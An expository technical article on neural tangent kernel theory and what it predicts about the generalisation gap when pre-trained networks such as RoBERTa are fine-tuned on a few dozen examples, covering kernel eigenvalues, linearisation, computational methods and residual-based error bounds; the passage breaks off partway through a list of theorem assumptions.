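# Neural tangent kernel theory and the generalisation gap in fine-tuned networks: what it predicts about training sample size

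## What a generalisation gap is and why fine-tuning on few examples raises a question

The generalisation gap of a machine-learning model is the difference between its error on new examples and its error on the examples it learned from. The larger the gap, the less reliable the model's training error is as a guide to its performance on new data. Fine-tuning, now a standard practice, takes a network that has already learned from a huge body of text or images and adjusts it to a particular task using a small labelled set. The network may have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers and the labelled set a few dozen examples. Fine-tuned networks often perform well on new examples even so, although older learning theory suggests they should not. One explanation treats fine-tuning as regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, and derives from it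 how error should depend on the number of examples.

### Two errors and their difference

A loss function scores a single prediction. For film reviews the simplest choice is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Training error is the average loss over the n labelled examples that the model trained on. Test error is the average loss over fresh examples from the same source. (Strictly, it estimates the expected loss over everything that source could produce, but with a large test set the distinction matters little.) Then

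generalisation gap = test error − training error.

Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) rearranges this definition so that test error equals training error plus the gap. This is a tautology, but it is useful because optimisation can drive down the training error, and whatever test error remains is the gap. Some papers use "generalisation error" to mean the gap, while others use it to mean the test error.

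Both errors must use the same loss. A network can classify every training review correctly and still have a squared loss above zero, because its numerical outputs miss their targets. A small gap does not by itself mean that a network performs well. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained network, which does about equally badly on seen and unseen data and so has a gap close to zero.

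### Thirty-two film reviews

RoBERTa is a language model that learned by filling in words blanked out of a large collection of text. This stage, called pre-training, needs no human labels. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) adapted the large version of RoBERTa to SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences that people have labelled favourable or unfavourable. They used 16 examples of each kind, so n = 32, and training could change every weight in the network. They added "It was" and a blank to the end of each review, then trained the network to prefer "great" in the blank after a favourable review and "terrible" after an unfavourable one, such as "No reason to watch it".

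Over five random draws of the 32 reviews, the fine-tuned network labelled 92.7% of the test sentences correctly on average. Fine-tuning on the full training set, which runs to thousands of sentences, gave 95.0%. (The 32 is slightly flattering, because Gao and colleagues chose their training settings on a further 32 labelled reviews.)

### How a network reaches zero training error

A model is over-parameterised when it has more trainable parameters (p) than training examples (n). Fitting such a model exactly, if it is linear, means solving n equations in p unknowns. If the inputs are linearly independent, these equations have infinitely many solutions, whatever the labels are.

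The conclusion also holds for neural networks, which aren't linear. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n distinct inputs in d dimensions. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line so that they fall at n different points, and places one hidden unit's threshold just before each point. The first point then switches on one unit, the next point two, and so on. This gives a triangular system of equations for the output weights, which always has a solution because there are no zeros on its diagonal.

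The same group showed that ordinary training finds such solutions in practice. They trained an image classifier called Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark. With the explicit safeguards against overfitting turned off, it fitted every training label and classified 85.75% of test images correctly. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the network again fitted every training label, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

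When training error is zero, the gap equals the test error. In the CIFAR-10 runs, it was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that label noise sets a minimum for the gap. If one label in twenty is wrong at random in both the training and test data, no classifier can have a test error below 5%, so a network that fits its training set perfectly has a gap of at least 5 points, however much data is added. Researchers still dispute why perfectly fitted networks generalise at all.

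### What parameter counting predicts

If a classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training error is an average over n independent draws and typically differs from its true error by something of the order of 1/√n. For n = 32, Hoeffding's inequality puts the gap below 22 percentage points with 95% confidence. The bound is tighter if the classifier gets all 32 examples right. A classifier with true error ε does this with probability (1 − ε)³², which drops below 5% once ε passes 9%. So 32 correct answers from a classifier that could not overfit would only show, with the same confidence, that its true error is at most 9%. The fine-tuned RoBERTa could overfit, yet its test error was 7.3%.

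Training picks its function after seeing the data, and the argument above no longer applies. Classical theory gets round this by demanding a small gap for every function the model could have become, all at once. It adds up the probabilities of failure, and the longer the list of candidate functions, the weaker the guarantee. A network has infinitely many settings, so in place of the length of the list the theory uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family of functions can label in every possible way. At 95% confidence the bound in Hardt and Recht's textbook reads

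gap ≤ √( (VC · ln n + ln 20) / n ).

For linear models, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. It can be larger for networks of rectified linear units, the most common simple kind. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the maximum VC dimension of these networks grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights.

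Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) ask in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* why a model with 10⁸ or more parameters doesn't overfit a couple of dozen examples. With p = 10⁸ and n = 32, the bound is about 3,300, even if we generously assume that the VC dimension is only p. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is true but excludes nothing, and theorists call it vacuous. Lowering it to 1 would take about two billion labelled reviews.

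Sharper constants would not make a bound that depends only on p and n informative, as the random-label experiment shows. Inception had the same p and n in both runs, but the gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels. Such a bound gives the same value for both runs, so it must be at least 90 points.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of flexibility. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter but an infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can separate any number of suitably placed points in any way. Conversely, if the inputs have length at most D and the weight vector has length at most 1/γ, linear classifiers have a VC dimension of about D²/γ², however many parameters they contain. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020)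 fine-tuned a RoBERTa model by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a random projection spread over the full set of weights, and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. They also derived generalisation bounds that do not depend on the number of parameters.

Better bounds therefore exist, but they have limits too. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for many over-parameterised models, even a bound tailored to the training algorithm cannot always be tight. Much of the recent theory tries to predict the average error for a given kind of data instead of guaranteeing a worst case. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift and lists kernel methods among the settings where the mathematics of learning can be solved outright.

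### Ridge regression, kernels and eigenvalues

Kernel theory usually uses squared loss, (f(x) − y)², where y might be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. Practitioners normally train classifiers with a different loss, but theorists use squared loss because it turns the problem into linear algebra.

Let each input x be a list of p features and let the model be linear, f(x) = w·x. Ridge regression picks the weights w that minimise

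Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + δ‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights, and the ridge, δ, sets how heavily. For any δ above zero there is exactly one solution, even when p is far larger than n. As δ shrinks to zero (the "ridgeless" case), the solution approaches the smallest w that fits every label. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the error, reaches the same w without a penalty if it starts from w = 0. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to w, so w stays in the space that those n inputs span, and only one point in that space fits all the labels.

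This allows a rewriting on which everything else depends. The prediction for a new input becomes a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with α = (K + δI)⁻¹y.

Here k(x, x′), called a kernel, is the inner product of the two inputs' features, y is the list of labels, I is the identity matrix, and K is the n × n table of similarities among the training inputs. The features may be any fixed transformation of the raw input, so a kernel method can represent very complicated functions. The calculation no longer involves p. For the film reviews, K is a 32 × 32 table whether there are ten features or ten billion.

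The eigenvectors of K show much of what a kernel can learn quickly. An eigenvector is a pattern of labels that K only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Suppose two training reviews each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.8 to each other. The pattern "same label", (1, 1), has eigenvalue 1.8, and the pattern "opposite labels", (1, −1), has eigenvalue 0.2. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along a pattern by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. With η = 0.5, the factors are 0.1 and 0.9, so removing 99% of the error takes two steps if the reviews share a label and 44 if their labels differ. This is sensible because the reviews are very similar under the kernel, so training favours functions that treat them alike.

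A ridge penalty has a similar effect but does not depend on training time. The model fits a fraction λ/(λ + δ) of each pattern, so with δ = 0.2 it fits 90% of the "same label" pattern and half of the other. With 32 reviews there are 32 such patterns, or directions, and the model learns each at its own speed.

The puzzle about neural networks also appears in kernel methods, which are simple enough to analyse. Zhang and colleagues used a kernel with no ridge to fit the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, exactly, and got a test error of 1.2%. Adding a ridge did not improve it. When they first passed the images through a wavelet transform, which changes the features and therefore the kernel, the error halved to 0.6%, even though the length of the solution w rose from about 220 to 390. Picking the smallest solution therefore determines which function a given kernel produces,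 but it can't be used to judge whether the kernel was a good one for the task.

### Three questions for the theory

If fine-tuning amounts to regression with a kernel, the theory should predict how the gap shrinks as n grows. For example, it should predict whether training on 64 reviews instead of 32 would halve the error or barely reduce it, and at what level the error would stop improving.

An explanation of why fine-tuning works with few examples should also account for what pre-training contributes. With the "It was" prompt and no labelled reviews, RoBERTa-large got 83.6% of the SST-2 test sentences right, so it had only part of the task left to learn from the 32 examples. But when Gao and colleagues dropped the prompt and trained a new output layer along with the rest of the network, 32 examples brought it only to 81.4%. How one presents the task to the network evidently matters too.

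It is also unclear whether real fine-tuning follows the theory. Ridge regression keeps its features fixed, but training can change a network's features, and with them the similarities between reviews. How much do the features change over a few dozen examples, and on which tasks?

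## How the tangent kernel describes fine-tuning and training error

Ridge regression needs a fixed list of features for each input, and a pre-trained network's gradients can serve as those features. The gradient for an input has p entries, one per weight, each giving the change in the network's output per unit change in that weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, these entries stay nearly constant, and training the network amounts to linear regression with the gradients as features.

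### Expanding the network around the pre-trained weights

Suppose the network has a single output, f(x; θ), where θ is the list of all its weights. For the film reviews, this could be the score of "great" minus the score of "terrible". Let θ0 be the pre-trained weights, f0(x) the output before fine-tuning, and g(x) the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ0. The first-order Taylor expansion is

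f(x; θ) ≈ f0(x) + g(x)·(θ − θ0).

The right-hand side is the linearised model. It is linear in the weights but not in the input, because g(x) can be as complicated a function of a review's words as the network's output is.

A toy network with two weights, f(x) = a·w·x, shows where the approximation fails. At a = w = 1, the gradient with respect to the weights is (x, x). If both weights rise to 1.1, the true output is 1.21x and the linearised model gives 1.2x. If they rise to 1.5, the outputs are 2.25x and 2x. The error comes from the product of the two weight changes, so moving the weights five times as far makes it 25 times as large.

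The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two inputs' gradients:

k(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′).

The kernel value for two reviews is large when the same weight changes would raise both outputs, so a training step that raises one also raises the other. In the toy network, the kernel is (a² + w²)xx′, which changes from 2xx′ at the start to 4.5xx′ once both weights are 1.5. Training is in the kernel regime, also called lazy training, when the kernel barely changes and the linearised model stays accurate.

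### How fast the training error falls

Let X stand for the n training inputs, y for their labels, and r0 = y − f0(X) for the residual, which is what the pre-trained model still gets wrong. Take the loss to be half the sum of squared errors (the half only tidies the algebra). Gradient flow is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights move continuously:

dθ/dt = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) g(xᵢ).

Each example pushes the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to its remaining error. Taking the inner product of both sides with g(x) gives the change in the output for any input x, whether or not it is in the training set:

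df(x)/dt = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

The weights no longer appear explicitly in this equation. It also holds exactly for the real network if we recompute k from the current weights at every moment. The linearised model keeps k at its initial value, which makes the equation solvable.

On the training inputs themselves, the remaining residual r obeys dr/dt = −Kr, where K is the n × n table of kernel values. Now split r into the eigenvectors of K, each scaled to length 1. The component c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes at the rate −λc, so

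c(t) = c(0) exp(−λt).

This is the small-step limit of the factor 1 − ηλ per step, with t equal to the step size η times the number of steps. Averaging the squared errors over the n examples gives

training error at time t = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ(0)² exp(−2λᵢt).

The labels affect only the starting values cᵢ(0). The eigenvalues depend only on the inputs and the pre-trained weights, so one can calculate how fast each direction will train before labelling any reviews.

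For losses other than squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces the error (*Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, 2025), and the training equations no longer have simple exponential solutions. With cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, some outputs keep growing as long as training continues. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, found that the linearised model can drift much further from the real network late in such training.

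### The final predictor and its ridge version

Adding up the changes over time gives the linearised model's output at time t:

f(x) at time t = f0(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − exp(−Kt)) r0,

where k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the n training inputs. If K is invertible, the exponential vanishes in the long run and leaves

f(x) = f0(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f0(X)).

On the training inputs, k(X, X)K⁻¹ is the identity, so every output equals its label. Fine-tuning in the kernel regime is ridgeless kernel regression that starts from the pre-trained model's output and fits the residual, meaning the labels minus that output, instead of the labels.

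The ridge version adds the penalty δ‖θ − θ0‖² to the sum of squared errors. Its solution is

f(x) = f0(x) + k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹(y − f0(X)).

The penalty applies to the distance from the pre-trained weights. Ordinary weight decay penalises the distance from zero, so it doesn't lead to this formula.

A ridge also sets a minimum training speed, because each direction now converges at the rate λ + δ. Shin, Rho and Kang (2026), in *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, rely on this when they replace a predictor trained for a finite time with its long-run limit. Without a ridge, no minimum speed holds for every dataset, because the smallest eigenvalue can be arbitrarily close to zero.

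### Two training reviews and one test review

Suppose two training reviews have the kernel matrix

K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]],

and a test review has kernel values of 0.8 with the first and 0.6 with the second. The eigenvectors of K are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.5, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5.

If the pre-trained model's output is too low by 1 on both reviews, the residual is (1, 1). Multiplying by K⁻¹ divides it by 1.5, so the test prediction moves by (0.8 + 0.6)/1.5 ≈ 0.93. If the output is too low by 1 on the first review and too high by 1 on the second, the residual is (1, −1), and the test prediction moves by (0.8 − 0.6)/0.5 = 0.4.

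| | Residual (1, 1) | Residual (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Residual left at t = 2 | 5% | 37% |
| Training error at t = 2 (1 at the start) | 0.002 | 0.135 |
| Time to remove 99% of the residual | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| Shift in test prediction at t = 2 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Final shift in test prediction | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Final shift with ridge δ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Training error eventually reaches zero for both residuals, but the generalisation gap can be very different. Suppose the test review also needs a correction of +1. With the residual (1, 1), the prediction falls short by 0.07, a squared error of about 0.004. With (1, −1), it falls short by 0.6, a squared error of 0.36. The second error is larger because the residual requires opposite corrections for reviews that the kernel treats as similar. This cause is general, although one test review is far too few to measure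 a gap.

Any other residual is a mixture of these two patterns. Suppose the first review needs a correction of 1 and the second is already right. The residual (1, 0) is the sum of half of each pattern. The shared half trains faster and raises the second review's output by as much as 0.19, at about t = 1.1, before the slower half brings it back down. Training on one example can temporarily worsen the output for another that the pre-trained model had got right.

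### Which theorems apply to a pre-trained network

The algebra so far holds for a model linearised around any weights, random or pre-trained. It does not show that a real network follows its linearised model, and most theorems on that question concern networks that start from random weights.

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel and studied fully connected networks whose weights start as independent Gaussian draws. At any finite width, the network's kernel, called the empirical NTK, depends on the draw and changes during training. They proved that, as the layers grow infinitely wide, the initial kernel converges to a fixed kernel, the infinite-width NTK, which depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. For smooth enough activation functions, it then stays at that limit during training.

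The limit exists because the kernel is a sum over many hidden units, so their random differences average out. The kernel stays constant during training because the change in output is spread across the units, so each one changes less in a wider layer.

Lee and colleagues bounded the linearisation error for squared loss. If the infinite-width kernel has no zero eigenvalue on the training data and the step size is small enough, the output of a network of width m stays within order 1/√m of its linearised model throughout training, with high probability over the random initial weights. For finite networks, they found that the empirical NTK at the start of training predicted the course of training better than the infinite-width NTK did. Their explanation is that training moved the kernel by order 1/m, while the random initial weights had already put it about 1/√m away from the infinite-width limit.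 They also found that the linearisation error grew with the size of the training set, though greater width could offset this.

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the standard theory: independent random initial weights, infinitely wide hidden layers, particular scaling factors, infinitesimal steps, unlimited training time and weights that barely move. Fine-tuning violates the first assumption. Pre-training has adjusted RoBERTa's weights to one another, so they are no longer independent and the averaging argument does not apply to them. The infinite-width formula does not help either, because it contains nothing that pre-training could have changed.

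Work on fine-tuning uses the empirical NTK at θ0 because it depends on pre-training. However, this kernel is no longer guaranteed to stay constant during training, so researchers have to test the linearised model's accuracy on real tasks. The exception is fine-tuning that trains only a linear output layer, where the network and its linearised model are identical, as Lee and colleagues note. Training is then exactly kernel regression, whatever the network's width and wherever its weights came from.

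The initial output f0 also differs between the two settings. In a wide random network, it is noise. Jacot and colleagues show that after training it contributes a random term that averages to zero over random initialisations and disappears at the training points. In fine-tuning, f0 is the pre-trained model's prediction, which is often good.

### The shape of the decay in a real kernel

Jacot and colleagues also computed the NTK's eigenvalues for a network of width 10,000 on 512 handwritten digits from MNIST. The three largest eigenvalues (of K divided by the number of examples) were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first direction was almost constant, meaning that it changes every output by nearly the same amount. By these figures, it trains 42 times as fast as the second.

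They then gave networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 a target that differed from the initial output only along the second direction. In the infinite-width limit, the output should move in a straight line to the target, and the distance should shrink exponentially. Wider networks followed this prediction more closely. The narrower networks reached the target sooner than the theory predicts. Jacot and colleagues suggest this happened because these networks' kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as a larger step size. The toy network with two weights behaves the same way when its weights grow.

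Since the directions with large eigenvalues train first, stopping early leaves the others mostly unlearned. Jacot and colleagues offer this as a reason why early stopping reduces overfitting, because the small-eigenvalue directions tend to be noisier. That is plausible for many datasets, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. If the pre-trained model's errors lie mainly in small-eigenvalue directions, early stopping will leave most of them uncorrected.

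### When training error can reach zero

If an eigenvalue of K is zero, exp(−λt) stays at 1 and the residual along that direction never shrinks. Suppose two reviews have identical gradients, so that every entry of K is 1. The eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and no amount of training in the kernel regime can give the two reviews different corrections. Training error can reach zero for every possible set of labels only if K has no zero eigenvalue. (A particular set of labels may still be learnable if its residual happens to have no component in the zero directions.)

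K has no zero eigenvalue exactly when the n gradients are linearly independent. This requires p ≥ n. In fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, p is millions of times larger than n, but that doesn't ensure that the gradients are independent.

In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Zhong (2022) analysed the linearised version of a two-layer network with m hidden units and d-dimensional inputs. Training changes only the first layer, so the number of trainable parameters is p = md. They assumed that d is large, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the initial weights are random. They proved that, with high probability, the kernel matrix K has no zero eigenvalue once p exceeds the number of training examples n by a factor that grows as a power of the logarithm of p. The model can then fit any labels.

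The theorem also implies that when n is much larger than d but much smaller than d², the smallest eigenvalue is close to the variance of the activation function's slope at a random Gaussian input. For a rectified linear unit, the slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so this variance is 1/4. Each diagonal entry of K is about 1/2 in the same units, so even the slowest direction trains reasonably fast.

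In simulations with d = 20, training error dropped abruptly to zero as p passed n, so the logarithmic factor is probably an artifact of the proof. Test error was very large when p was close to n and fell as either one grew. Montanari and Zhong proved that once p is much larger than n, the test error differs from that of an infinitely wide network by order √(n/p), ignoring logarithmic factors. Adding parameters then barely reduces test error, and only more examples help.

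More complex target functions need more training examples. If the inputs have d dimensions and there are between d² and d³ training examples (400 to 8,000 for d = 20), the model fits every training label but learns roughly only the linear and quadratic parts of the target function. On new inputs, the unlearned parts of the kernel act like an added ridge penalty, which is a form of effective regularisation.

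Inputs spread evenly over a sphere have no structure for pre-training to exploit, and real kernels are quite different. Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, studied trained image classifiers whose empirical NTKs had a largest eigenvalue more than 10¹² times the smallest. Gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. At that limit, removing 99% of the residual along the slowest direction would take more than two trillion steps. Although such a kernel has no zero eigenvalue, training error in the kernel regime would not reach zero in practice unless the residual lay mostly outside the slow directions.

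Adding a training example can never raise the smallest eigenvalue of K or lower the largest. In the example with two reviews, adding the test review to the training set (with a kernel value of 1 with itself) changes the eigenvalues from 1.5 and 0.5 to about 2.28, 0.54 and 0.19. The slowest direction then takes 24 units of time to lose 99% of its residual, up from 9.2. Fitting a few dozen examples exactly therefore takes less training time, as well as fewer parameters, than fitting a large set that contains them.

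These results hold for arbitrary labels because K does not depend on the labels. This is consistent with the random-label results of Zhang and colleagues, though nobody has shown that their network trained in the kernel regime. Zhao (2026) argues more generally in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how it learns features.

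### Computing the kernel of a network with many outputs

For a network with O outputs, such as one score per class, each pair of inputs has an O × O block of kernel values, one for every pair of outputs, so K is an nO × nO matrix. For 32 film reviews and two outputs, K is 64 × 64 and easy to store, but the gradients need far more memory. With 10⁸ parameters, storing one gradient for each of the 32 reviews takes about 13 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Because the kernel is a sum over layers, a program can process one layer at a time and avoid storing all the gradients at once.

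The full kernel needs much more memory for larger datasets. Ameli and colleagues calculated that it takes 2.9 terabytes for MNIST and 13.1 exabytes for ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

*Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) compares three ways to compute the kernel's entries. The obvious way is to find every gradient by backpropagation and take the inner products. For two images, 1,000 outputs and 10⁷ parameters, this takes about 10¹³ multiplications. A second method multiplies the kernel by a vector without forming those inner products. It runs one backward pass through the network for one input, then feeds the resulting weight change into a forward pass for the other. Repeating this once per output gives all the entries for that pair of inputs. For fully connected networks, this reduces the computation by a factor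 roughly equal to the number of outputs.

The third method uses the structure of the layers. In a fully connected layer, the gradient with respect to the weight matrix is the layer's input multiplied by the signal that backpropagation sends to its output, entry by entry. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore

(inner product of the two layer inputs) × (inner product of the two backpropagated signals).

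If the layer is 1,000 units wide, this replaces a million multiplications with about two thousand. Novak and colleagues could handle fully connected networks up to 64 times larger this way. For image classifiers with 1,000 outputs, the method was often the only one of the three that could compute a full block. The result is always exact, but K stays the same size.

To shrink K itself, many researchers use one output's kernel for all the classes. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022) instead adds up all O outputs, divides the sum by √O and takes the kernel of the result. This reduces an nO × nO table to an n × n one, which cuts memory by a factor of O² and computation by a factor of up to O³. For ten classes, those factors are 100 and up to 1,000. In effect, the method treats a ten-way classifier as ten separate yes-or-no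 classifiers that share a kernel.

Mohamadi and colleagues proved that the error of this approximation shrinks as 1/√m, but only for random initial weights. In the finite networks they examined, the kernel values linking different outputs were often far from zero. The approximation is better justified when fine-tuning adds a new, randomly initialised output layer on top of the pre-trained ones. Averaged over the random draws of that layer, every class has the same kernel and the values linking different classes are zero. This argument doesn't apply when fine-tuning reuses the pre-trained output layer, as with the "great" and "terrible" prompt.

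### Approximations from 2025 and 2026

Rounding errors become a serious problem when eigenvalues span twelve orders of magnitude. Ameli and colleagues found that going from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers could make small eigenvalues negative, and the residuals in those directions would then grow during training. They therefore developed a method that processes the matrix in blocks on disk, and applied it to the full 500,000 × 500,000 kernel of a ResNet50 image classifier on CIFAR-10. Computing the log-determinant, the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, took 8.8 days. Extrapolating from a small part of the data gave the same number to within 0.02% in an hour and a half, but this gives only a single summary of the eigenvalues and can't be used to make predictions.

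Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, approximate the kernel. They replace the training set with a much smaller synthetic one whose gradients span nearly the same directions, which cuts the number of gradients by a factor of 20 to 100. They then compress the gradients by applying random projections and removing redundancy among them. On a mid-sized image task, these steps together reduced computation and storage by a factor of about 100,000 while preserving predictive performance. The method works because a few large eigenvalues account for most of each class's kernel.

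Setting the kernel's small eigenvalues to zero may do little harm to predictions, but it makes the predicted training error level off at the residual that lies along their eigenvectors. With the full kernel, the predicted error would keep falling slowly towards zero.

Shin and colleagues found a related problem when they used the kernel to work out how much each fine-tuning example contributes to test accuracy. This requires refitting the model on many subsets of the training data, which they did using the ridge formula with the empirical NTK at the pre-trained weights instead of actual fine-tuning. They fitted the labels directly and left out f0. Keeping only the directions with the largest eigenvalues made the calculation up to 22 times faster, with similar results. The Nyström method, an approximation that takes less computation, rebuilds K from a sample of its columns. They proved that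 it can exactly reproduce the predictions of a model fitted to the full training set and still give badly wrong values for individual examples.

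## Error bounds and the part of the task that pre-training has left to learn

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound is vacuous for large networks because it covers every function the network could represent. In the kernel regime the weights move only a short distance, so training can reach only a small share of those functions. Several bounds on test error use this distance in place of the number of parameters. In fine-tuning, the distance depends on the residual, the part of the labels the pre-trained model still gets wrong.

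### A bound for training from scratch

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of m rectified linear units. The first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation s, and training changes only these weights. Each output weight keeps its random starting value of +1/√m or −1/√m. Inputs have length 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1. If m is large enough, s is small enough and gradient descent runs for long enough, then with high probability

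test error ≤ √(2 yᵀK⁻¹y / n) + a term of order √(log(n/λmin) / n).

K is the matrix of infinite-width NTK values for all pairs of the n training inputs, and λmin is its smallest eigenvalue. The logarithm also contains the accepted probability that the bound fails. The loss can be any function between 0 and 1 that is zero for an exact prediction and never changes by more than the prediction does, such as the absolute error capped at 1. For labels of ±1, the same bound holds for the share of wrong classifications. Training error is close to zero by this point, so the formula also bounds the generalisation gap.

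The factor yᵀK⁻¹y measures how awkward the labels are for the kernel. If cᵢ is the component of the labels along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, then

yᵀK⁻¹y = c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + … + cₙ²/λₙ.

Labels along small-eigenvalue directions therefore raise the bound most. For this network, two inputs at an angle φ have kernel value cos φ · (π − φ)/(2π). If two training inputs are 60° apart, the diagonal entries of K are 1/2, the off-diagonal entries are 1/6, and the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. The labels (1, 1) give yᵀK⁻¹y = 3, and the labels (1, −1) give 6.

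The first term of the bound shrinks as n grows only if yᵀK⁻¹y grows more slowly than n. Arora and colleagues proved that for a linear target, y = β·x, yᵀK⁻¹y never exceeds 9‖β‖², however many examples there are. They proved similar limits for even powers of β·x and for sums of such functions. When β has length 1, the first term is at most √(18/n), which is 0.75 for 32 examples and 0.1 for 1,800.

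With random labels, by contrast, the bound rules out no level of test error. Averaged over random ±1 labels, yᵀK⁻¹y equals the sum of the 1/λᵢ. Every diagonal entry of K is 1/2, so the eigenvalues add up to n/2 and the sum of their reciprocals is at least 2n. The first term of the bound therefore stays at about 2 or more for any n. When Arora and colleagues trained networks on two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, the first term rose almost in step with the test error.

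### Where the proof needs small movements

In the linearised model, gradient descent ends at the nearest weights that fit the labels. If the starting output is close to zero, the total change in the weights is ZK⁻¹y, where the columns of Z are the n gradients. Since ZᵀZ = K, the squared length of this change is

yᵀK⁻¹ZᵀZK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y.

The square root of yᵀK⁻¹y is therefore the distance B that the weights travel.

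The next step in the proof is to measure how well the networks within distance B of the start can fit noise. This means giving the training inputs random ±1 labels, finding the network in this family whose outputs correlate best with them, and averaging that correlation over random draws of the labels. The average, called the Rademacher complexity, is about B/√(2n) here. A standard theorem limits the gap to twice the Rademacher complexity, which gives the bound's first term, 2B/√(2n), plus a sampling term.

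Besides a short total distance, the proof needs each hidden unit to move very little, by order 1/√m, so that almost every unit stays on the same side of its threshold for a given input. If many units switched on or off, the gradients would change and the network would no longer be nearly linear in its weights. The resulting correction to the Rademacher complexity is of order 1/(s√m), so it vanishes as the network gets wider.

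The final bound does not contain the width m, so adding parameters does not loosen it. However, the convergence theorem that Arora and colleagues build on requires m to be at least of order n⁶/(λmin⁴s²), and n⁶ alone is about a billion for 32 examples.

### The scale of the random start

The derivation assumed that the network's output starts near zero. With random weights, the starting outputs have a typical size of about 0.7s, and the network has to correct these as well as learn the labels. Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, write out the resulting extra term in the bound, which is of order √n · s/λmin. For this term to vanish as n grows, s must shrink faster than λmin/√n. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they found that λmin did not increase with n, so the output scale really would have to shrink as the training set grows.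 (Arora and colleagues meet this requirement by taking s to be at most of order λmin/n.)

Kim and colleagues go further and argue that a shrinking s invalidates the theorem. They reason that the trained weights stay close to the initial ones, so the trained output must stay close to the initial output, which tends to zero while the labels do not. This doesn't follow, because if each of m units changes by order 1/√m and has an output weight of order 1/√m, the changes can add up to order 1, which is how a lazy network fits its labels. The required width also grows as 1/s², which keeps each unit's movement small compared with its starting weights.

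The replacement bound is still useful. It keeps s constant, removes the extra term and replaces y with y − f0(X). The bound is for squared error and has an unspecified constant, but it shows that the relevant quantity is the distance between the labels and the network's initial outputs.

### The residual replaces the labels

Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, proved the corresponding result for fine-tuning. With r0 = y − f0(X) for the residual,

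test error ≤ 2√(r0ᵀK⁻¹r0 / n) + a term of order √(log(n/λmin) / n).

The theorem holds with high probability under these assumptions:

- The network has two layers of the kind that Arora and colleagues studied, with fixed output weights, inputs of length 1, labels between −1 and 1, and the same choice of losses.
- Before pre-training, the first-layer weights are independent Gaussian draws whose scale s is at most of order λmin/n.
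- Pre-training uses the same network and also stays in the kernel regime. The width must exceed 1/s² times a polynomial in n, the number of pre-training examples and 1/λmin.
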